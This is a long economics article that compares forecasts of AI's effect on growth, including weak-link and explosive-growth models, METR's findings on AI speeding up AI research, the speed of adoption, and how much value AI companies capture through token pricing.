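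Most workers depend on land, buildings and equipment, so the protection Restrepo describes is probably weaker in practice than in his model. In both models, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital once AI can do all essential work. In Restrepo's, most of that capital is computing.

Much therefore depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do some essential share of the work, say 5%, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at that work, and workers collect almost all the income. They suggest that this work could include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If machines can eventually do these tasks too, all income goes to the owners of capital and growth explodes. When they fit the model to past data on American business,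 the two scenarios look the same for the next 75 years.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of explosive growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising but stays finite at any date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. In practice, some physical limit would prevent this, so the model would break down.

Full automation of production can bring about a Type I explosion. Machines make more machines, so the economy grows at a rate set by how much it saves and how productive its machines are. Ordinary technical progress then raises the growth rate year after year. To get a Type II explosion the easiest route is to automate research as well, since better ideas then lead to more machines, which produce still more ideas. In symbols, if A is the stock of ideas and φ measures how much existing ideas help to find new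 ones, the simplest version is

growth of A per year = A^(1 + φ)

Output explodes only if φ is above zero. The evidence that Aghion and colleagues cite suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find, which points to a low or negative φ. They write that AI may be better at finding ideas but can't change which ideas are there to be found. They also note that output can explode without full automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, automating half of the tasks in production and in research could be enough, provided new ideas raise output strongly.

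Jones and Tonetti combine all this into a single index, and output in their model explodes if the index is above 1. The index is 0.95 if machines keep improving at the pace American business has seen since 1950, and 2.06 if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Even in the faster case, output doesn't explode until around 2060, because weak links hold it back for decades.

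An index of 0.95 is too close to 1 to rule anything out. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 with everything else unchanged would move the index to about 1.3. The historical data are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in past decades, a step they call a "heroic measurement". On that basis, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business, but the lead shrinks to 0.1 points if ChatGPT's estimates of automation were double the true figures. The minimum lead across industries also changed between drafts, from 5 points in the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), posted in February, to 3 by the end of March.

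In Restrepo's model, growth does not explode even when AI does all the science, because ideas get harder to find and computing capacity grows at a fixed rate no matter how rich the economy becomes. In Aghion and colleagues' model, a richer economy builds more machines, which make it richer still. How much economic growth speeds up data centre construction therefore matters as much as how capable the AI is.

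AI research is the most advanced test of this loop, because AI already does some of that research. Cunningham and colleagues, economists mostly at universities and at METR, which evaluates AI models, ask when progress in AI would keep speeding up by itself, with no growth in staff or computing. They measure each step by how much its result improves when its input improves by 1%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% gain in AI's capability speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 0.8%. Multiplying these gives 0.4. If existing algorithms also help to find new ones, with a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.7. Progress speeds up by itself only when the total exceeds 1, so here it would gradually fizzle out.

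Their rough estimate puts AI below that threshold in September 2026. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on how much engineers say AI speeds them up. That figure has been rising lately, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They would need much better data from AI companies, including how much computing each company uses to run AI for research, for which they found no public figures.

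Even a loop above the threshold might start slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and calculates how much AI software must improve before progress runs ten times faster. Its central numbers give about 8.5 doublings, or roughly a 360-fold improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops the assumption of full automation and derives the condition from how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which outsiders can observe today.

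Faster AI research won't necessarily speed up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most paid work requires. An AI gets clear feedback to learn from when it speeds up software or writes a proof that a computer can check, but much less when it manages a hospital ward. AI could therefore become superb at making itself more efficient while remaining mediocre at much paid work. Progress could also come in spurts. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double in efficiency once, after which another part of the system limits further progress.

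Revenue can also close the feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which AI companies spend on more chips and data to make better AI. This is already happening inside those companies and doesn't require faster national growth, but the cash spent this way doesn't reach shareholders.

### Compute, energy, land and physical work

Some inputs stay scarce no matter how intelligent machines become. Korinek and Suh add one such input, which could be minerals, land or energy, to their business-as-usual scenario, in which people always have some tasks left. They give the input 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Capital can't accumulate fast enough to keep labour scarce, because each extra machine has less of the fixed resource to work with. Growth, which had been steady at 2%, eventually stops. The result depends on the total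 supply of the resource being fixed, but mines, power plants and solar farms can expand for a long time before they reach the planet's limits.

Physics sets a harder limit. Aghion and colleagues contrast the 100 billion-fold increase in computing speed with the modest improvement in power plant efficiency. Carnot's theorem caps the share of heat that an engine can turn into useful work, and greater intelligence can't change that. If output depends on processes with such limits and σ is below 1, those processes will determine how fast the economy grows.

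Physical work is a similar constraint, at least for now. A superintelligent AI without robots could rapidly become more capable while output barely grew, because people would still have to do work such as laying bricks. The constraint would loosen if the AI could invent better machines quickly. In one version of Aghion and colleagues' model it disappears, because progress in thinking speeds up progress in physical technology without limit. Restrepo assumes the constraint away by counting the energy and equipment that a robot needs as part of its computing. Neither approach includes an estimate of how quickly factories could build the robots, which might matter more to an investor than whether they eventually do.

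Computing capacity is scarce for now, so Korinek and Suh expect its owners to make very high returns while AI is spreading. But unlike land, chips and data centres can be added. Once there are enough of them, they earn no more than other capital, even in an economy where AI does almost all the work.

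## Why do forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so widely?

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that economists and AI researchers have published forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to yearly growth over the next decade. A $32.5 trillion economy, the size of America's, would reach about $40 trillion after ten years at the low end, and about $450 trillion if it grew by 30% a year. The forecasters disagree about which work AI can do, how soon firms will use it, and whether it will speed up research as well as ordinary production, and many of them are also answering different questions.

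### The forecasts side by side

Most of the rows below come from Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, which lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The last two rows are newer. The first is a Goldman Sachs projection, as reported in Cook (2026), *AI and GDP Great Unlock on the Horizon*. The second comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with proven track records and the general public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

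| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Horizon | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity growth up 1.5 points a year | Ten years after widespread adoption | Rating the tasks in each job |
| April 2024 | Acemoglu | US TFP growth up 0.07 points a year | Ten years | Share of tasks times cost saving |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | Productivity growth up 0.7 to 1.3 points a year | Ten years | Acemoglu's formula, and comparison with past technologies |
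| March 2025 | Epoch AI (GATE) | World growth of about 30% a year | 2035 | Simulated economy |
| March 2025 | European Central Bank | Euro area TFP growth up 0.3 points a year | Ten years | Acemoglu's formula |
| April 2025 | International Monetary Fund | European productivity growth up 0.2 points a year | Five years | Acemoglu's formula |
| June 2025 | OECD | US and UK labour productivity growth up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Ten years | Cost savings traced through industries |
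| September 2025 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | US GDP growth up 0.15 points a year | 2035 | Share of tasks times cost saving |
| January 2026 | Goldman Sachs, reported by Cook | US potential growth up 0.3 points a year | Early 2030s | The bank's projection |
| February 2026 | Expert survey | US growth of 2.5% a year, against a usual forecast of 2.0% | 2030 | Median answer |

Some forecasts are for total factor productivity (TFP) and others are for labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Labour productivity rises both when TFP rises and when workers get more equipment. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to allow for the extra investment, which would turn Acemoglu's 0.07 points into about 0.1.

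Some of the forecasts also rely on one another or share a method. In May 2024 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a calculation in which AI leaves GDP almost 30% higher after ten years. Its economists started from the assumption that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, partly because Goldman Sachs had forecast that much. The European Central Bank and the IMF used Acemoglu's formula with European data. A tally of the forecasts on each side therefore counts a few methods several times.

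The forecasts from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because they were made after chatbots appeared but before AI could work on its own for hours. Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast of 1.5 percentage points and its later forecast of 0.3 can both be right, since a small effect in the early 2030s could come before a larger one. The 2023 forecast starts at widespread adoption, and Goldman's economists noted that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, kept his method when he published *The simple macroeconomics of AI* in a journal (Acemoglu, 2025).

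### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's method is based on Hulten's theorem, under which a saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by that part's share of all costs times the percentage saved there. If fuel makes up 2% of an economy's costs and better engines cut fuel bills by 10%, productivity rises by about 0.2%, because the economy can produce the same goods with 0.2% fewer resources.

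For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, according to a 2023 study of which tasks language models could help with.
2. Firms could profitably automate 23% of that work within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work. The 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision.
3. AI saves an average of 27% of the labour cost of each task it takes on.
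4. Labour is only part of the cost of production, about 57%.

Gain in TFP = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

That works out to 0.07 points a year over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers the total to 0.53%, because the 27% saving comes from tasks that AI learns easily, and he expects AI to save less on tasks where the right answer depends on context.

Other economists have put very different numbers into the same kind of formula. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make people in cognitive jobs 30% more productive and that those jobs account for 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 18%, about 25 times Acemoglu's figure. Aghion and Bunel reread the evidence on each input and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his annual figure.

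The 20% is the most clearly outdated input, because the 2023 study rated tasks against the language models of its time. In 2025, Penn Wharton's economists estimated that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP. The 27% is probably also too low for tasks that AI now completes by itself, because the early experiments measured people working with a chatbot's help. Penn Wharton expects savings to grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

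The 23% is harder to judge. Companies often had to pay for computer vision systems built around their own needs, whereas a general language model can do thousands of different tasks, so more tasks should now be worth automating. But the 23% also depends on how many firms will automate them within ten years. Adoption has stayed low, and US Census Bureau data in May 2026 showed it below 10% in most sectors, according to AI Frontiers.

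| Work AI could affect | Share automated within ten years | Labour saving | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 46% | 27% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 46% | 50% | 5.2% |

Generous updates to all three inputs make the gain more than seven times as large, but that still adds only about half a percentage point to annual growth. An economist would need a different formula to forecast explosive growth.

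There are good reasons to do so if AI becomes much more capable. Hulten's theorem holds each task's share of costs fixed, which is accurate for small changes. In the earlier example, where AI made half of an economy ten times as productive, fixed shares would overstate the gain if the two kinds of work were hard to substitute and understate it if they were easy to substitute. The error is small for a 27% saving on 5% of tasks, but it would be large if AI did most of the economy's work.

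The formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing today's work. Penn Wharton warns that its own version ignores new products and improvements in quality, and neither version allows for AI speeding up scientific research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply to the 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper, goes through the channels by which he thinks AI could raise productivity and examines why his result is so much smaller than his colleagues'. Automating existing tasks is only one of these channels. Acemoglu justifies leaving out most of the others by arguing that ten years is too short for them to matter much. He may be right, but the argument gets weaker the faster AI improves.

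### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, models how spending on AI affects GDP. In the model, investment buys chips and better algorithms, combined into a single measure called effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. People, AI and ordinary capital then produce output, part of which pays for more AI, and the cycle repeats.

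In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much the whole world saves and invests, aiming to give households as much consumption as possible over time. The model has no companies competing for customers.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with its model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all useful tasks. For growth to exceed 30%, AI must be able to do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that such fast growth required so little automation.

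Much of the difference between forecasts depends on how well the automated tasks can stand in for the others. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. In their formula for weak links, unlimited AI work on 30% of tasks raises output by 73% at GATE's elasticity and by 17% at theirs, if nobody changes jobs. GATE's default increases the gain by letting people move to the remaining tasks. But a 73% gain equals only about three years of 20% growth, and growth could continue at that rate only if AI kept taking over more tasks.

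Potlogea and Ho also tested harsher assumptions: AI developers who capture little of the benefit of their research, investors unsure whether AI will ever get beyond 30% of tasks, and displaced workers who never find other work. With all three assumptions combined, growth was still 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks. That is about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

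The investment figures are a serious problem for the model. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of the world's output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned to put into their Stargate data centres. The planner would spend so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so having machines do their work even a few years sooner is very valuable. Even when the model includes cautious investors and developers who capture little of the benefit, spending is about 15% of world output. Either investors were missing very large returns in 2025, or they could see obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho can't say which, although they count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little.

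GATE leaves out several things that would slow growth, including the time firms take to adopt new technology, the difficulty of building robots and the market power of AI companies. It also leaves out progress unrelated to AI, and it can't represent AI software that improves itself very quickly without the whole economy speeding up too, so in these two respects it is too cautious.

The model's builders don't treat its default result as a forecast. Potlogea and Ho consider its 23% growth for 2027 extremely unlikely, and Ege Erdil, the lead author, has written that he doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. Erdil and two other authors, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, later founded the start-up Mechanize, so they now have a financial interest in the argument.

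### Extrapolating what AI can do

Many people who work on AI start from what it can do rather than from the economy. They measure its abilities, fit a trend and work out when it will reach some important point, such as doing all of a researcher's job. They then forecast growth by imagining what such an AI would do to the economy. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei thinks AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, while the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for economies that double, apparently within a year, in the 2030s.

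The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, has published the most detailed version. One of its methods uses the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how fast the amount above 1 doubles and extends that trend until a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI.

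Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI now makes programmers twice as fast and that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every four months. If a company could do without programmers once AI made them ten times as fast, it would reach that point in about 13 months. If it needed a hundredfold speed-up, it would take about 27 months. A doubling time of eight months would double both waits. The estimated date is therefore fairly insensitive to the threshold but very sensitive to whether the trend continues.

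In August the project's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The project uses this term for AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

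| What they extrapolate | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| AI company staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, fitted to METR's findings | February 2027 |

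The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods depend on evidence about one company.

That evidence comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark results, computing use and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though they were quite unsure about this.

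Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the headline figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR's researchers treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

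A second METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that publicly available models are improving fast at the skills AI research needs. It reports that these skills are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for anyone who extrapolates them.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's safety policy requires it to observe or expect its models improving at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In early November, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and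 on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Investors have reason not to treat the filing as a measurement, because a company can meet the threshold through its own expectations. A company selling shares also benefits if buyers believe its products are about to improve very quickly, though it would face lawsuits if it made the claim up. The outside reviewers went further than the company. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had done so by July.

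Extrapolation has a mixed record. Forecasters surveyed for Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected AI to score 1.1 on RE-Bench, a test of open-ended machine learning problems, and it scored 1.13. They expected 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and it reached 80.9%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been less accurate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. METR's report then suggested that AI was speeding up progress more than they had expected. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

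### From capable AI to growth

A superhuman AI researcher would not by itself make the economy grow faster, and most economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* think that even very capable AI would change growth only moderately. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Assuming that happened, they predicted growth of around 4% a year and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050.

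The 4% is close to what weak links would suggest. Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity implies that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.7 points a year to normal growth of 2%, or about 3.7% in total. The experts surveyed disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it would arrive.

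That finding may be out of date. The survey closed in February 2026, nine months before METR's report, and the experts might now think rapid progress more likely. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports two other reasons for caution. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled answers towards past trends, and its most extreme scenario may have been milder than what AI companies have in mind.

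Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about which tasks will be left for people. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where AI can learn from a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a patient's cough or teaching a class of teenagers. Korinek thinks tasks lie on a continuous scale of difficulty and AI will keep moving up it. AI Frontiers suggests testing this with pay. If the hard tasks stay hard, nurses' and teachers' pay should hold up while copywriters' pay falls. METR's findings don't resolve the disagreement, because AI has sped up Anthropic's work most demonstrably on tasks with clear answers, which are easy in Acemoglu's sense.

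Cotra estimates that AI must make Anthropic's researchers work about ten times faster to double the overall pace of progress, partly because researchers still need computing to test their ideas and each new idea is harder to find than the last. If a tenfold speed-up in thinking only doubles progress in AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers, bottlenecks would probably limit the gains even more on a building site or in a hospital.

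Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will make the economy richer once or make it grow faster permanently. Penn Wharton expects the gain to level off, with AI raising GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek instead assume that AI will help people innovate, raising annual growth by one percentage point. Together with their 18% gain, this nearly doubles output in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third in the official projection they started from.

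AI is already speeding up some research. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solves in hours problems that once took biologists months, according to AI Frontiers. But a new drug still needs years of trials, and the same analysis found that, as of May, patents per researcher had not risen and drug approvals had not become faster. These measures change slowly, so they probably wouldn't show a real acceleration in its early years.

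### How fast firms adopt it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because people, companies and laws change much more slowly than AI models. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained little until its owners redesigned the building and the work to suit it. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20, according to AI Frontiers.

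Medicine shows why AI's effect on growth might take a long time to arrive. AI reads some medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to rely on it must satisfy device regulators, insurers and licensing boards, and nobody is sure who pays when the software misses a tumour. Better AI doesn't remove these obstacles. An investor who expects the full effect in twenty years would pay little for it today.

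Defenders of faster forecasts reply that this wait isn't happening. One speaker in Epoch AI's podcast discussion *AI in 2040* said AI was spreading "extraordinarily fast", without the roadblocks people expected. Revenue is the best evidence for this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Unlike electricity, AI can also do some of the work of its own adoption, such as connecting old software systems or writing the documents that regulators ask for.

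Both sides describe something real. According to a survey quoted in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 88% of organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of their business, but only about a third have begun to scale it up. AI revenue can multiply while a small number of customers, many of them software companies, do most of the buying. It is also growing from a low base, as Anthropic's run rate of $68 billion equals about 0.2% of American GDP.

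In a working paper described by ProMarket, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron argue that economists focus too much on what AI can do now, and too little on how fast it will spread and how much of each job it will eventually reach. Using their model, they estimate that AI would add about $2 trillion to output in the long run, or roughly 6% of American GDP, and eliminate about 20 million American jobs.

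New companies could speed up adoption considerably. An accounting firm founded around AI has no old way of working to change, and it can take customers from firms that adapt too slowly. A new hospital has the same advantage but needs the same licences as an old one. Adoption will therefore probably be much faster in lightly regulated office work than in health care, which accounts for roughly 18% of American GDP.

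## How much of the value that AI creates would AI companies keep?

An AI that does someone's work more cheaply creates value equal to the difference between the person's wage and the cost of running the AI. Value capture is how the buyer and the seller divide that difference. The seller wants a price close to the wage, and the buyer wants one close to the running cost. If several companies sell AI that does the work equally well, the buyer usually gets the larger share, because each seller would rather cut its price than lose the sale.

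### From a $100 wage to a profit

Suppose a firm pays $100 in wages for a short market report, and an AI model can write one that is just as good. The model reads 200,000 tokens of background material and writes 40,000, including its own notes. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often part of a word. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the list price of Anthropic's top models in September 2026 as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, the firm would pay $2 for the reading and $2 for the writing.

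Anthropic spends much less than $4 on running the model. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and had revenue of $16.28 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, or 60 cents for the report. The AI therefore saves $99.40, of which the firm keeps $96 and Anthropic keeps $3.40. The table compares this split with the splits at two invented prices.

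| | Seller without rivals | List price, September 2026 | Many equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $80.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Customer saves | $20.00 | $96.00 | $99.00 |
| Seller spends on running the model | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Left for research, staff and profit | $79.40 | $3.40 | $0.40 |

An analyst who measures the market by wages would count $100 in all three cases.

The $3.40 isn't profit yet. Kahn estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the half-year, but figures from the research firm Sacra imply that it spent about $8.9 billion on all computing, including serving customers. On Sacra's figures, computing for research and other purposes took about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, or $1.60 of the $4. Anthropic also paid for staff and sales, and it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of the year.

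Training a model costs the same whether it writes one report or a billion. Once the model is trained, the company gains from selling a report at any price above the 60 cents it costs to produce, so companies with equally good models will keep undercutting each other until almost nothing is left to pay for the next model. A frontier AI company can recover its research costs only if customers think its model is better than the cheaper ones, or find it troublesome to switch.

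### What innovators kept in the past

The Yale economist William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate of how much innovators keep. His 2005 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, used data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm earns from an innovation before others copy it. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version, reports that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit.

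Two numbers produce that figure. When an innovation lowers costs, the innovator at first keeps about 7% of the saving as profit and passes the rest on in lower prices. Nordhaus judged that imitation then erodes this profit by about 20% a year, while the saving itself continues. With a discount rate r, a permanent saving of $1 a year is worth 1/r today, and the innovator's shrinking stream of profit is worth 0.07/(r + 0.20). Dividing the second by the first gives

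Innovator's share = 0.07 × r/(r + 0.20)

At a discount rate of 9%, the innovator would keep about 2.2% of the value. If imitation were slower, so that profits eroded by only 5% a year, that share would rise to 4.5%.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over every kind of improvement, including many that nobody could patent or sell, so a single company can keep a far larger share. His data end in 2001, when Google was still small and Facebook didn't exist. The figure also measures profit, so an innovator's revenue can be a much larger share of the benefit. Nordhaus's figure is still a useful starting point. If AI saved the world's employers $30 trillion a year, 2.2% of that would be $660 billion a year for all the innovators, including chip designers. That is slightly less than the free cash flow that OpenAI and Anthropic alone would need ten years from now in Peterson's main calculation.

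With the internet boom in mind, Nordhaus imagined a "new economy" that made up 5% of output and whose productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If its entrepreneurs had kept 90% of the benefit, their companies would have gained $6 trillion in value, close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. If they had kept 2.2%, the gain would have been about $150 billion, scaled in proportion. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would make a similar mistake by valuing the discovery at today's gold price, since gold would soon cost little more than lead. Market estimates based on today's wages have the same weakness, because AI could lower the price of the work it takes over.

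Farming, which Sequoia cites as a precedent, is the clearest historical case of machines taking over almost an entire sector. Its share of spending shrank as its products got cheaper. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that workers kept their share of national income because the relative price of farm goods collapsed. The companies that built the tractors did well, but the wages of all the farmhands they replaced would not have been a sensible basis for valuing them.

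Cognitive work could shrink less than farming did. People don't eat 25 times as much when food gets cheaper, but firms might buy 25 times as much software or research if its price fell from $100 to $4. Also, many small farms sold identical wheat, whereas only a few companies make the best AI models. How much value those companies keep therefore depends heavily on how easily customers can switch between models.

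### Falling prices and easy switching

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied business purchases through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. They found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, which would cut the cost of a $30 job to about 3 cents.

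Customers' bills didn't fall that much, because most customers moved to better models. Over 2025, the average price paid for input tokens stayed near $1 per million, while the price for output tokens moved between about $2 and $4. AI companies usually keep a model at its launch price and release its successor at a similar price, so customers get more capability for the same money. If a company stopped improving its models, rivals would soon offer equally good ones for almost nothing.

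The cheapest rivals are usually open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Demirer and colleagues found them about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same test scores. By December 2025, 90 companies were running models for customers on OpenRouter, up from 27 a year earlier, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open-weight models. The leading models and makers also changed quickly. None of the ten most used models in December had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

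Open-weight models have gained users rapidly since then. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway that sends customers' requests to many AI models. In June 2026 open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens, up from 11% in April, but received under 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In July their share of tokens reached 36% and their share of spending reached 8.6%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). On one day in August their share of tokens hit a record 62%, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

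Much of the gateway's July price fall came from routing, in which a customer sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. The average price per token fell 13.6%, but it would have stayed flat with June's mix of models. Three in five of the teams that used the gateway heavily changed at least a quarter of their mix. Customers can also switch to cheaper models from the same company. OpenAI's volume on the gateway nearly doubled in July, but the value of that volume at list prices rose only about 15%, because most of the added work went to its cheapest GPT-5 model.

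Whether lower prices raise or reduce total spending depends on how much more customers buy. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a company running an open-weight model cuts its price by 1%, its usage rises by slightly more than 1%, which would leave its revenue about the same. Some of that usage must come from competitors running the same model, so if they all cut prices together, total usage would probably rise by less than 1% and total spending would fall. But the estimate is based on day-to-day price changes, so it leaves out new uses that take firms months to build. On Vercel's gateway, spending rose 37% in July even as the average price fell, but the service is young and growing fast, so it may have gained customers for other reasons.

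### Why some customers pay more

Data from the same gateway is strong evidence that AI companies can still charge a premium. In July, Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens. The last column below divides each group's share of spending by its share of tokens.

| Models on Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
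| Anthropic | 30% | 65% | 2.2 |
| Four open-weight developers | 36% | 9% | 0.2 |
| All others, including OpenAI and Google | 34% | 26% | 0.8 |

Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average of everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. In coding, where customers of Vercel's gateway use AI most, Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending, while the cheap Chinese developer DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens. Failed code can take a programmer an hour to fix, so a model that fails less often is worth far more than the few dollars saved by using a cheaper one. Vercel concludes that AI companies compete on price mainly in the parts of the market with the least money.

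These figures come from one gateway whose customers are mostly building software, and they leave out any discounts because Vercel values usage at list prices. Customers there can switch models by changing one line of code, which makes the premium more impressive but also fragile. Anthropic has no model in the lowest price range, so customers who want to cut costs have to go elsewhere.

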